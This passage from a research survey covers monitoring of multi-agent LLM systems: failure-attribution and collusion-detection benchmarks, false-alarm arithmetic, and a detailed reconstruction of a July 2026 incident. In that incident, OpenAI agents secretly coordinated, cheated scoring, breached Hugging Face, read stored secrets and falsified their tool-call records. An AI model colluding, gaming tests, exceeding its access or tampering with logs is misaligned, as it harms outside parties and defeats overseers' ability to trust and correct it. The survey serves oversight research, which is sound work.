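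llmmas-otel creates faults and leaves the detecting to other tools. It is useful for studying how a small disturbance spreads through a group, but engineers can only inject faults that they have thought of. Its present list covers messages, tool calls and model calls. It has no specific fault for a shared file that one agent changes while another is using it.

### Early warnings of wasted work

A simple warning can be useful if it comes before a failing run has used up its budget. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability*, tested this with three agents, one to direct the work, one to search and one to run computations. The team gave them 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires search and tool use. The software warned when, for example, the agents repeated an action, stopped finding new information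 or had several tool failures in a row.

In 98 runs the agents produced an answer that the directing agent marked as usable, and in 67 they did not. Of the 67 failed runs, 56 had triggered a warning. Stopping those 56 runs at the first warning would have saved, on average, 58.1% of their tokens.

However, the study's totals imply that 27 of the 98 usable runs also triggered a warning, so stopping every run at its first warning would have discarded more than a quarter of the usable answers. The real loss might be smaller, because a usable answer could still be wrong. Li and colleagues checked 30 of the usable answers and found that only 12 were right.

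They recommend using a warning to redirect the agents instead of stopping them, for example by telling them to vary their searches. In a trial on ten tasks, eight runs gave usable answers. Only one of the two failed runs triggered a warning, and it used 30.4% of its tokens after the warning, compared with an earlier average of 63.8% for similar tasks. One run is too few to show that redirecting works.

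The directing agent chose every action in this system, so its transcript would contain most of the repeated steps. A monitor that followed only this agent could probably have given many of the same warnings.

### Detectors that use the interaction graph

In an interaction graph, each node is an agent and each link shows that one agent influenced, or could have influenced, another. *SAIGuard* (2026) compares several detectors that use these graphs. One of them, G-Safeguard, places each agent's messages at its node and applies a graph neural network, which repeatedly updates the numbers at each node using those of its neighbours. After two updates, an agent's score also reflects agents two links away. G-Safeguard learns from labelled examples to classify each agent as harmful or harmless. DOMINANT, an older method, needs no labels. It tries to rebuild the graph and flags the agents that it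 rebuilds badly, much as LumiMAS does with runs.

These detectors might find an agent that spreads a false claim through a series of mild messages. They are less suited to a group in which no single agent is harmful, such as the three bidders who follow the parity rule, because they assess agents individually. A graph made only from messages also has no link between two agents that influence each other through a file.

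*MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 anomaly detectors, including some that use graphs, on recorded runs of agents solving escape-room puzzles together. A program checked each action against the correct result and labelled it right or wrong without human help. The team recorded 5,200 runs with five models. The test set contained 17,180 actions, about a fifth of them wrong.

The detectors relied heavily on labelled examples, and their performance varied with the model behind the agents. Errors that led to later errors were among the hardest to detect, and these are often the ones engineers most want to find. Checking only the final result would also miss errors, because between 7.7% and 30.4% of the wrong actions, depending on the model, occurred in puzzles that the agents still solved.

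Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) use an interaction graph in *EAIR* to look for failures that arise between agents. In one of their simulated workplaces, five service agents can each compensate a customer up to a limit, and the company also caps the customer's total compensation. Suppose each agent may pay up to €50 and the cap is €80. If two agents each pay the same customer €45, both payments are within the agents' limits, but the total exceeds the cap.

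An auditing agent receives the messages, tool calls and results of such a run, together with the company's rules. The team removes any labels that would reveal the expected failure. The auditor builds a graph of the agents, tools and documents, which can connect two agents that never exchanged a message. It then identifies where a rule first failed and cites steps from the run as evidence. A program checks that those steps exist, and a separate assessment checks that they support the conclusion.

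Of the tests described here, this one comes close to a collective failure that no single record shows, but the auditor has a written rule to check. If an agent looks up the customer's earlier payments before making its own, its transcript also contains the evidence, so the breach is absent from the individual transcripts only if the agents skip that lookup.

### Finding the agent and step that caused a failure

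Failure attribution is the task of finding what caused a run to fail. Work on it usually starts from Who&When, a 2025 benchmark. According to *FALAT* (2026), the benchmark contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, and human reviewers marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run.

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains the two main scores. Agent accuracy is the share of runs in which a method names the right agent, and step accuracy is the share in which it names the exact step. If a planner takes ten of a run's twenty steps and one of those ten caused the failure, naming any of the ten gets the agent right, but only one of them is the right step.

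*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) claims the best step accuracy on both parts of Who&When, one with automatically generated teams and one with hand-built teams, for EMFA, a method that models how an error spreads from one step to later ones. Every method in the comparison was markedly worse at finding the step than at finding the agent. With only 184 runs, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so a small lead is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

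Exact step accuracy may be stricter than an engineer needs. *DeFA* (2026) and *FALAT* also report how often a method comes within a few steps of the correct step, which would usually be close enough for a person to find the error.

A newer and much larger benchmark, Who&When Pro, contains 12,326 failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), its developers made each one by inserting one error into a successful run, and kept only those that then failed. The labels are therefore based on a tested cause instead of a reviewer's judgement. But inserted errors can leave traces that reveal where they are, so *BLADE* (2026) removed this data in its tests. It also withheld the correct answers to the tasks, which an operator would rarely have.

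Most attribution methods work only after a run has ended. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies of agent logs. None of the 16 studies on diagnosing failures offered a method that works during a run, while four of the nine on detecting anomalies did.

One method in the survey, DoVer, tests a suspected cause by changing the message or plan and running the later steps again. If the run now succeeds, that is much better evidence than a plausible explanation. An operator can rerun a programming task, but not a payment that has already reached a customer or a trade that has moved a market.

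Attribution also assumes that a single agent and step are at fault. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent System Operations* that failures in planning and dividing work often have no single faulty agent. For example, two agents may each wait for the other to finish. A method that must output one agent and one step will do so even in these cases, which may lead an engineer to make the wrong repair.

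### Tests of hidden collusion

Some researchers use probes, which are small classifiers that examine a model's internal activity while it works. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) introduces NARCBench, a benchmark for detecting agents that collude in secret. In one of its tests, the agents hide information in ordinary-looking text. Even strong Claude models could not identify these conversations from the transcripts unless they first received a few examples of the type of code used.

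The study also tested its probes in settings where agents colluded without being instructed to. In one setting, the transcripts mentioned the coordination in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. Probes trained on instructed collusion worked only partly in these settings.

High scores on such tests can mislead. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) reports an alarm that caught 93% of cases with 1% false alarms, but mostly by recognising which agents had been told to collude. The study therefore added agents that received the same instruction and refused. In another test, all the agents received the same prompt and could choose whether to collude. The probes still picked out the colluding agents, even from messages written before those agents had said anything suspicious, so some of the signal seems to reflect collusion itself.

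*Beyond the Transcript* (2026) tested a collusion monitor on simulated auctions. AUROC is the chance that the monitor gives a random case of collusion a higher suspicion score than a random normal case. It was 0.993 when all bidders used the same model and 0.854 when they used different ones. In markets of up to 100 bidders using the same model, it stayed at or above 0.917.

With 100 bidders there are 9,900 sender-receiver pairs, and the monitor had to check at most about 20 of them. Checking so few requires knowing where the cartel's members had arranged to pass information, which an operator would not know. Companies that rent a model over the internet usually cannot inspect its internal activity either.

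### What the benchmarks contain

The tests differ in what their labels mark, and this determines what a good score means.

| Test | Contents | What the labels mark | Could one agent's record reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LumiMAS | Normal and faulty runs of small applications | Attacks, invented facts and bias | Usually |
| Early warnings on GAIA | 165 runs by three agents | Whether the answer was usable | Usually |
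| Who&When | 184 failed runs | Responsible agent and step | Usually |
| Who&When Pro | 12,326 runs with an inserted error | Responsible agent and step | Usually |
| MAADBench | 5,200 escape-room runs | Wrong actions | Usually |
| EAIR | Simulated workplaces | Broken company rules | Depends on what each agent looked up |
| NARCBench | Mostly instructed collusion | Collusion | Often, if the record includes the instruction |
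| Simulated auctions | Bidders with a hidden cartel | Collusion | Depends on access to the model |

None of these tests seems to confirm that every individual record looks normal and then measure whether a detector can still find the group's behaviour. EAIR and the uninstructed collusion come closest. A high score on the others is good evidence that a tool finds faults, but weak evidence that it would find coordination.

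A fairer test could shuffle partners, as in the laboratory games. Suppose 100 groups of pricing agents have settled on high prices without exchanging messages. The tester makes 100 sham groups by combining price records of agents from different groups. Each record then appears in one real group and one sham group, so a monitor that examines records one at a time can do no better than chance at telling real groups from sham ones, and any monitor that does better must be using relationships between the records.

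The tester would have to replace run identifiers and align the times so that a detector couldn't spot the sham groups from mismatched clocks. Shuffling would also be too easy to spot if the agents had exchanged messages or used a shared file, because the contents would no longer match. In those cases the tester could use a no-interaction control instead.

The normal cases in a test should include groups that cooperate as intended, groups that react to the same outside event, and agents that refuse an instruction to collude. Normal cases should greatly outnumber harmful ones, as they would in practice. The test should also include at least one kind of collective behaviour that is new to the detector's developers, since an operator will not always know what to look for.

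Real logs would help too, but researchers need to know what unconnected agents would have done. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) analyses the records of a public wiki where thousands of agents left messages in mid-2026. According to the study, an earlier investigation showed that the agents coordinated but did not use an explicit null model to measure how much. A null model is a calculation of the patterns that would appear without coordination.

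### False alarms among 1,200 agents

A test that compares every two agents becomes hard to use as a deployment grows. Among 1,200 agents there are 1,200 × 1,199 ÷ 2 = 719,400 pairs. If the test has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it raises about 719 alarms in each time window even when nothing is wrong. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each alarm would need about 60 hours to check one window. Comparing agents in threes, which the parity rule would require, gives about 287 million combinations and 287,000 false alarms per window.

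The figure of 719 is an average, and the alarms may arrive in bursts. Each agent belongs to 1,199 pairs, so one agent that behaves oddly for a harmless reason could set off hundreds of alarms at once. Software can combine alarms that involve the same agent or resource into a single case, which saves reviewers' time without discarding evidence.

Engineers can also group the agents before testing. If the 1,200 agents work in 100 teams of 12, there are only 6,600 pairs within teams, and the same test raises about seven false alarms per window. Running one test per team, for example on its total correlation, would raise about one false alarm every ten windows. Neither approach would detect coordination between teams. Engineers could also test pairs from different teams that use the same file or queue, but they would still miss connections that nobody knew about.

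Another remedy is to require stronger evidence before raising an alarm. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing the acceptable chance of any false alarm by the number of tests. To keep that chance at 5% per window across 719,400 tests, each test's false-alarm rate can be no more than about one in 14 million.

The correction makes detection slower. If two independent agents would pick the same one of two suppliers half the time, ten matches in a row would meet a 0.1% threshold, but the corrected threshold requires 24. That may be acceptable if the agents choose every minute, but not if they choose once a month. Coordination that makes the agents agree only somewhat more often than chance would take far longer to confirm.

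The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict because it limits the expected share of alarms that are false, rather than the chance of any false alarm. It ranks the results from strongest to weakest and sets the threshold according to how many strong results there are. If about 100 pairs really coordinate and the operator accepts that 10% of alarms will be false, the threshold is roughly one in 70,000. The method is sensible when a false alarm takes only a few minutes to review, but the stricter correction makes more sense if an alarm automatically shuts agents down.

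All these calculations assume that the operator knows the detector's false-alarm rate, but small benchmarks cannot measure very low rates. If a detector raises no alarms in 100 normal runs (the size of each LumiMAS test), its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 independent normal cases with no false alarms.

### Baselines when models, prompts and tools change

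A detector trained on past behaviour may mistake an ordinary update for a fault. After Solomon and colleagues gave the agents in their trip planner a new tool for checking the weather, the share of normal runs that triggered an alarm rose from 25% to 89%. When they reworded one agent's description without changing its meaning, the share rose only to 27%.

Retraining the detector takes about five minutes on a graphics processor, but the original training used more than 2,000 normal runs of each application. A company that adds a tool every week may not collect enough normal runs before the next change.

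Switching models can change the baseline just as much. In MAADBench, agents on DeepSeek-R1 got 46.2% of one kind of observation step right, while agents on each of the four other models got more than 97% right. An operator who switched from one of those models to DeepSeek-R1 would see a surge in errors that was not caused by how the agents interact.

Each log entry should identify the versions of the model, prompt and tools, so that the operator can distinguish changes caused by an update from trouble in the group. The operator can then keep a baseline for each combination of versions and build a new one by running the updated agents on stored tasks before release. Alternatively, the operator can update a tenth of the agents first and compare them with the rest during the same hours. But the naming-game experiments suggest that a small trial can be misleading, because the group may behave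 differently once every agent has been updated.

Comparing real pairs of partners with shuffled pairs from the same period requires less historical data, because a new model that makes every agent favour supplier X raises agreement in real and shuffled pairs alike. The method still requires enough recent data, and shared events can make its results misleading.

Frequent retraining can also hide gradual changes. Suppose agents selling the same product raise their prices by 1% a week, and the detector retrains every week on the previous month. Each week looks normal compared with the last few, but after a year prices are about 68% higher. Operators should therefore also keep a fixed baseline from a period that someone has checked, and investigate large departures from it even when behaviour looks normal compared with recent weeks.

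## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Most tests of detection tools rely on faults that researchers created in systems of a few agents. In July 2026, a far larger group of agents misbehaved in ways nobody had planned, and investigators had to reconstruct the group's actions from the records. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they communicated through a shared package store, broke into outside systems and sometimes falsified their own records.

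The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit security flaws, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. Many agents had impossible tasks, so they looked for ways to cheat the scoring program. They attacked Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, mainly hoping to learn how that program worked.

Two reports on the incident appeared on 26 August 2026. OpenAI published a technical account of the attack, the warnings and its plans. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment apart from free use of its models. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their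 report.

Their investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response to the warnings, so OpenAI is the only source on who knew what. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* relies on the same report. Other evidence may emerge, because Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and other states have asked it to preserve documents.

### Five signals in eight weeks

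The table lists the main signals in OpenAI's report.

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Kind of signal | What staff did |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board in the package store, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Observed behaviour | No response reported |
| 27 June | A security tool detected a port sweep, which is a search for open network connections | Infrastructure alert | Traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the message board, and let the run continue |
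| 5 July | A monitoring system raised an alert after heavy agent activity had made the store unavailable | Infrastructure alert | Found that the store was compromised, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual identity-related requests | Infrastructure alert | Began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Stolen credentials that OpenAI had found matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced | Comparison of two companies' records | Informed Hugging Face and began containing the incident |

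The agents set up a new message board on 8 July. They breached Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, after the third signal and before the fourth. OpenAI's timeline lists no alert between 8 and 19 July. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents had joined the attack.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

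All three infrastructure alerts detected side effects of the agents' activity, and none measured communication between agents. For the first message board, the agents left messages in a store using credentials OpenAI had given them, so an alert for unauthorised access would not have detected it.

DORA's advice to alert on symptoms therefore only partly worked. Symptoms did appear inside OpenAI's systems, but the one that led to the discovery appeared six days after the attack ended.

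OpenAI and Hugging Face had each held part of the evidence for days, but the connection between their investigations became clear only when they compared it. Two of the credentials matched, and both investigations had also found the address of OpenAI's package store and the same account at an outside storage service.

### Why the warnings did not add up

By 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff knew from the logs that agents were using the store as a message board. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were not aware in early July that the board existed or that its messages were significant.

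OpenAI only partly explains this. It says that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it may take several specialist teams.

A likely explanation is that staff interpreted each signal in the usual way. A port sweep during a hacking test looks like part of the test, a store that stops working looks like an outage, and a compromised store points to a flaw that needs repair. OpenAI did repair the flaw and reported it to the store's developer. Staff could respond in all these ways without asking whether the agents were working together.

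The signals are also easier to connect now than they were at the time. OpenAI does not say how many other alerts its staff handled in those eight weeks, so it is hard to judge how much these signals stood out. The observation of 26 May is the hardest to excuse because it already involved both communication between agents and forbidden internet access. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

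### Shared credentials and lost attribution

Until early July, many research runs used the same credential for the package store. If a thousand runs log in with one credential, the store's log can show that one of them wrote a message at 10:15, but not which one. Staff also cannot revoke one run's access without cutting off the other 999.

OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research runs on 5 and 6 July, before the July message board existed. The credential therefore explains why attribution was lost in May and June, but not why investigators later had trouble identifying who wrote the July messages. Removing it did not give each run its own identity. In July, an agent could write to the store with only the minimal permissions needed to install packages, and the agents identified themselves by names they had chosen.

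The agents ran into the same problem when one of them posted under another's name by mistake and set off an unwanted action. At least 19 agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, and by the end of 13 July they had sent 429 signed messages, less than 1% of the total. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Even a valid signature would help an investigator only a little, because it proves that two messages have the same author but not which run wrote them.

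### Reconstructing the group

Wijk and colleagues had to rebuild the connections between agents from two kinds of record, the contents of the store and the agents' transcripts.

| Material | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| Entries in the relevant part of the store | 20 million |
| Entries in the agents' message format | 1.2 million |
| Distinct messages and files | More than 70,000 |
| Transcripts | 1,300 |
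| Model credits used for the analysis | $400,000 |

Most of the 1.2 million entries were fragments of files. After joining the fragments, the investigators counted about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages, and they believe they missed a few thousand more.

They also worked with an OpenAI researcher to examine the remaining 18.8 million entries. Most seemed to come from attempts to cheat on the tests, and they did not look like deliberate communication. On a first inspection, less than 5% looked like ordinary use of the store. An operator with a baseline for the number of new entries per hour might have noticed the unusual activity without reading any of the entries.

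Messages were often hard to understand without knowing what their authors had been doing. The investigators therefore used AI models to go through the transcripts section by section, pick out the most important messages that each agent wrote or read, and note the context. They then matched the writers with the readers. The collection contained about 110,000 messages, well above the actual number, partly because it included messages that agents had tried and failed to post.

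The matching produced something close to an interaction graph. One agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Many of its recipients passed work on to others, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received an assignment that traced back to the first agent. With so small a sample, the true share among all agents could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%. An agent at the end of such a chain might have a record of only the last handover.

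The transcripts had no times for individual actions. OpenAI supplied approximate start and end times and said that it could not recover the rest with the time and computing power available. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had seen the current time, such as by checking its computer's clock, and assumed that the steps in between were evenly spaced in time. If an agent saw 10:00 at step 100 and 10:10 at step 200, they would assign 10:05 to step 150. But if step 110 alone took eight minutes, step 150 would have happened at about 10:09.

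To test the method, they hid known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the largest error was about nine hours. These were mostly easy cases, because known times tend to occur close together.

Such errors can change who appears to have influenced whom. Three agents seem to have falsified their records earlier than the agent whose method later spread through the group. They may have come up with the idea independently, but the investigators could not rule out that the estimated times put events in the wrong order.

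### How much the records covered

For their first two visits, Wijk and colleagues had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI then took some 300 messages about the attack and looked for their authors. It found only a quarter of these authors in the transcripts, and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of agent activity.

For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board's location in the store, and found 1,196. This simple search worked much better than the first selection, even though the first had also used the board's location as one of several signs. Once staff knew about the June message board, they could in principle have run the same kind of search to count the runs using it.

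The investigators checked the larger set by drawing 100 messages at random and having an AI model search all the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. The model found the action for 93 messages and a probable author for six more. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the set includes the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. One failure in 100 is also compatible with a true share of about 95%, so "well over" may be slightly too confident.

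Even when the right agent was in the set, part of its record could be missing. Some transcripts ended early, and others lost recent activity when an agent's working environment reset itself. The transcripts therefore contain a little over 90% of what the agents did on the board.

OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages that passed through the store. Agents also exchanged some files outside the store, through other companies' services. The investigators believe these exchanges were a small share of the agents' communication, but they could look for them only in the transcripts they had.

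### Records that the agents had falsified

At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contain falsified tool calls, in which the recorded command or result differs from what really happened. The agents wrongly believed that a scoring program would read their transcripts to check for cheating. All the falsified entries that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests. The researchers cannot rule out more convincing falsifications, which would be harder to find.

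OpenAI, by contrast, says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. Both accounts could be true if those graders and monitors used a different log from the transcripts that the investigators received, or if the two teams were counting different attempts. Neither report resolves the discrepancy. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

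The disagreement matters for any monitor that relies on recorded tool calls, because those records could give a false account of what an agent did. A monitor that also read the agent's reasoning would have had a better chance of detecting the tampering. Agents wrote openly about it, made no apparent attempt to disguise their reasoning, and had to take preparatory steps that remained in the transcript.

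The contents of the store are also somewhat uncertain, because a log is weaker evidence once the agents it describes can reach the system that holds it. Agents tried to edit and delete messages, and the investigators found no case in which they succeeded. But OpenAI copied the store on 20 July, a day after agents had gained extensive control of the systems around it. That same day, Axios reports, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

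### Unreliable AI analysts

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators could read only a small part themselves. They delegated most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. The credits used came to about $300 per transcript.

The AI analysts made mistakes that a careful person probably would not have made. One left a lot of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an agent's malicious change to a Hugging Face repository without making clear that the agent had given the change a harmless-looking label. Wijk and colleagues found that the analysts often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading.

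GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, and OpenAI's internal research model had powered nearly all the others. The investigators saw no sign that their analysts lied, but weren't confident they would have noticed.

Such analysis can miss behaviour like the falsified tool calls, which an early search for deception did not find. The investigators found some while following up that search's results, and then designed a search specifically for tampering. That search also missed cases, including one by the agent that had founded the board. An organisation that uses models to monitor its agents should expect similar gaps when the behaviour is new.

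### The missing fields

Much of this work replaced information that the systems could have recorded when the events happened. Three fields would have made the largest difference.

| Question | What the investigators had | What they did instead | Missing field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which run wrote this message? | A name chosen by the agent | Searched all the transcripts | An individual credential for each run |
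| When did this action happen? | Approximate start and end of the run | Estimated from times the agent happened to see | A time for every action, from a clock the agent cannot change |
| Who read it afterwards? | Signs of reading in transcripts | Had AI models match writers with readers | A record of each read and write of the shared store |

With all three, an engineer could have built most of the interaction graph from a database query, even while the attack was under way. The investigators began on 29 July, more than two weeks after the attack ended.

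The third field, a record of reads, is less informative when an agent receives many messages at once. Agents often found messages by downloading a list of everything on the board, and one of them noted on 9 July that this list had reached 14 megabytes. The record would show that an agent had received thousands of messages, but someone would still have to consult the transcript to find out which of them it used.

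None of these fields would have solved the problem of 27 June, when staff learned of the message board but did not treat it as a reason to stop.

### Would monitoring every agent have been enough?

OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have detected the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Before the incident, OpenAI had focused such monitoring on internal coding work and paid less attention to research runs. If the claim is right, the failure was one of coverage and no new kind of monitoring is needed, which strongly supports the view that monitoring every agent well is enough.

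The transcripts make the claim plausible. Agents wrote excitedly about finding one another, and many acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. A large group also gives a monitor many chances to catch an agent, and more than 50 agents joined the main board within a few hours. If a monitor flagged one in 20 of the agents that joined, and the flags were independent, it would have a 92% chance of catching at least one of the first 50. In practice the chance would be lower, because agents on the same model tend to write alike, so a monitor that misses one may miss most of them.

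However, the claim is retrospective and comes from OpenAI, whose monitoring is in question. The company says it used hindsight to improve its reviews of past runs, so testing its present system on this incident may make that system look better than it is. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate, and the independent investigators did not test the claim.

A page would also have helped only if someone had acted on it. The June alert reached staff, who identified the message board and let the run continue. They might have decided differently if they had known how many agents were using it. A monitor that reads one transcript can detect that an agent is exchanging messages, but someone must combine the reports from many transcripts to learn whether two agents are doing so or 1,200.

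An alert on the number of runs writing to one location could also have given early warning. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, about two days before the first theft of internal data from Hugging Face. The alert might have come at least as early as the page that OpenAI describes. Like OpenAI's estimate, this one is made in hindsight, and nobody knows how often such an alert would fire during normal work.

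The incident is an easy case for monitors of single agents because the agents put their plans into words. It provides little evidence about silent coordination, such as sellers reaching a high price by watching each other. It also took place in a hacking test that lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's products. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its product instructions and software reduced the tendency to compromise outside infrastructure to less than 1% of the earlier level.

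### Behaviour reinforced in training

OpenAI calls the first message board "emergent", but its findings suggest that training may have contributed. It trains its models to work with other agents through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases during training, agents left notes in shared infrastructure and other agents found them. The agents began to cooperate this way even when the official tool was off, and training then reinforced the behaviour.

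In one training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the models generalised from training in which cooperation helped them succeed.

The three practical tests of emergence give mixed results. The behaviour belonged to the group, since agents divided up work, agreed on rules for pausing it, and sometimes risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others. Individual records showed that a group existed, but not its size or its chains of assignments.

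It is hard to tell whether anybody specified the behaviour. Training rewarded agents for results they reached by cooperating, but no one asked them to build a message board or attack another company. The pricing agents whose prompts an automated process had rewritten raised the same difficulty. It seems fair to say that nobody specified the board, although OpenAI's training made something like it more likely.

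The case for emergence is weaker on the stricter "cannot deduce" definition. Someone who had studied the training records could have predicted that agents would look for one another, though it would have been much harder to predict that 700 of them would attack Hugging Face.

The remedy also depends on where the behaviour came from. OpenAI erased every message on the old board when it switched to a fresh package store on 6 July, but two days later agents had found another way to leave messages in the new store. These agents ran on a model that OpenAI had trained partly while the old board was in use. Clearing the store had not removed their tendency to leave messages.

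A developer could test models for this habit one at a time, for example by leaving a note from an imaginary agent in a shared store and counting how often the model replies. The test would not predict what a thousand agents would do together, but it would identify models that need closer monitoring in groups.

Operators could also use failed tasks to decide which runs to check first. OpenAI's version of the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. These 198 made up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. An operator might therefore start with runs that have been stuck for a long time, especially if many are stuck at once.

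### A trigger for coordination between runs

As of 26 August 2026, OpenAI was still developing a procedure for misaligned behaviour to add to its incident response plan. The procedure will rank behaviours by severity and specify which ones staff must escalate, which teams must respond and who may pause a run. The behaviours it lists include "unauthorized cross-agent or cross-run coordination", attempts to get round boundaries and attempts to defeat other companies' security controls.

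Had this trigger existed, the observation of 26 May would have met it 46 days before the breach began, and the findings of 27 June would have met it 14 days before. On-call staff would not have had to decide for themselves whether messages between supposedly isolated agents were serious.

OpenAI is also extending chain-of-thought monitoring and aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that such an alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is building tools to stop whole sets of runs by type of workload, agent or test.

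The rule reverses the burden of proof that seems to have applied in June, when the run continued because nobody judged that it had to stop. But the rule works only if false alarms are rare. If a test launches 20,000 runs and one in 1,000 harmless runs triggers a severe alert, staff will receive about 20 false alerts and may have to pause legitimate research several times. They might then come under pressure to dismiss alerts quickly.

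It is less clear how OpenAI will detect coordination. The company calls its expanded monitoring "system-level oversight", but coordination is not among the signs it lists, such as deception, cheating and data theft. It also does not say that the monitors compare different runs. The monitors may catch an agent that writes about its partners, but agents that coordinate without mentioning it would be harder to detect.

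Someone must also define which coordination is unauthorised. A package store shares packages between runs by design, because it keeps a copy of what one run requests and supplies it to the next. In a log of reads and writes, this looks much like one agent leaving a file for another, so an alert on every such link would fire constantly. OpenAI could instead list the channels that agents may use and the kinds of file that belong in each, and escalate when several runs read something unlisted that another run created.

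## Agents with different owners: markets and agent social networks

OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations by comparing stolen credentials. They could do this because the two companies held most of the evidence and both wanted an answer. When agents belong to thousands of owners, nobody holds all the records, and some owners have good reasons to keep theirs secret. Financial regulators have dealt with this problem for decades, so automated trading is the best place to learn how to reconstruct collective behaviour across owners.

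### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. The trading programs behind this "Flash Crash" followed fixed rules and contained no language models, but they acted without waiting for a person and responded to one another through prices. The firms that ran them kept separate records.

The crash centred on the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, regulators concluded that a trader triggered it by selling 75,000 of these contracts to protect an existing investment. The trader's algorithm sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, and finished within 20 minutes. Chilton (2010), then a commissioner at the US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures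 Trading Commission (CFTC), valued the contracts at over $4 billion in *Crash Cart*.

A selling rule based on volume can create feedback. If 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the algorithm sells 9% of that number, or 1,800, in the next. If other firms buy those contracts and quickly resell them to one another, volume may rise to 50,000, and the algorithm then sells 4,500, even though no long-term buyer has arrived. Selling 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes at this rate required an average volume of about 42,000 contracts a minute.

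The final report by the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares, describes this kind of reselling. High-frequency traders use programs that may hold a contract for only seconds. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The E-mini stopped falling after its exchange paused trading for five seconds. By then the shock had spread because, as Chilton explains, traders who profit from price differences between markets had moved to other venues.

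### Reconstructing the crash from individual accounts

A public list of trades gives prices and quantities but not the traders' names, so a reader can't tell from the list alone whether ten sales were one contract passing through ten firms or ten investors selling for good.

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2010) used audit-trail data that linked each trade to an account. It sorted more than 15,000 accounts into six categories, including high-frequency traders, long-term buyers and long-term sellers. A 2011 draft concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash of 6 May 2010, but that their responses to the selling made it worse. The published version compares that day with the three previous days and reports that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell.

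These findings are compatible, because trading that is harmless in a calm market can do damage when somebody is selling heavily. They are also among the best real-world evidence that a group can fail while many of its members behave normally. A detector that compared the high-frequency traders with their own baseline might have flagged nothing.

The finding is about the traders as a category, so a few accounts may still have behaved unusually. The large sell order was also visible in one firm's records, and a good risk check might have stopped that firm's algorithm because it ignored the price. Monitoring each trader well could have caught the trigger, but probably not the reselling that amplified it.

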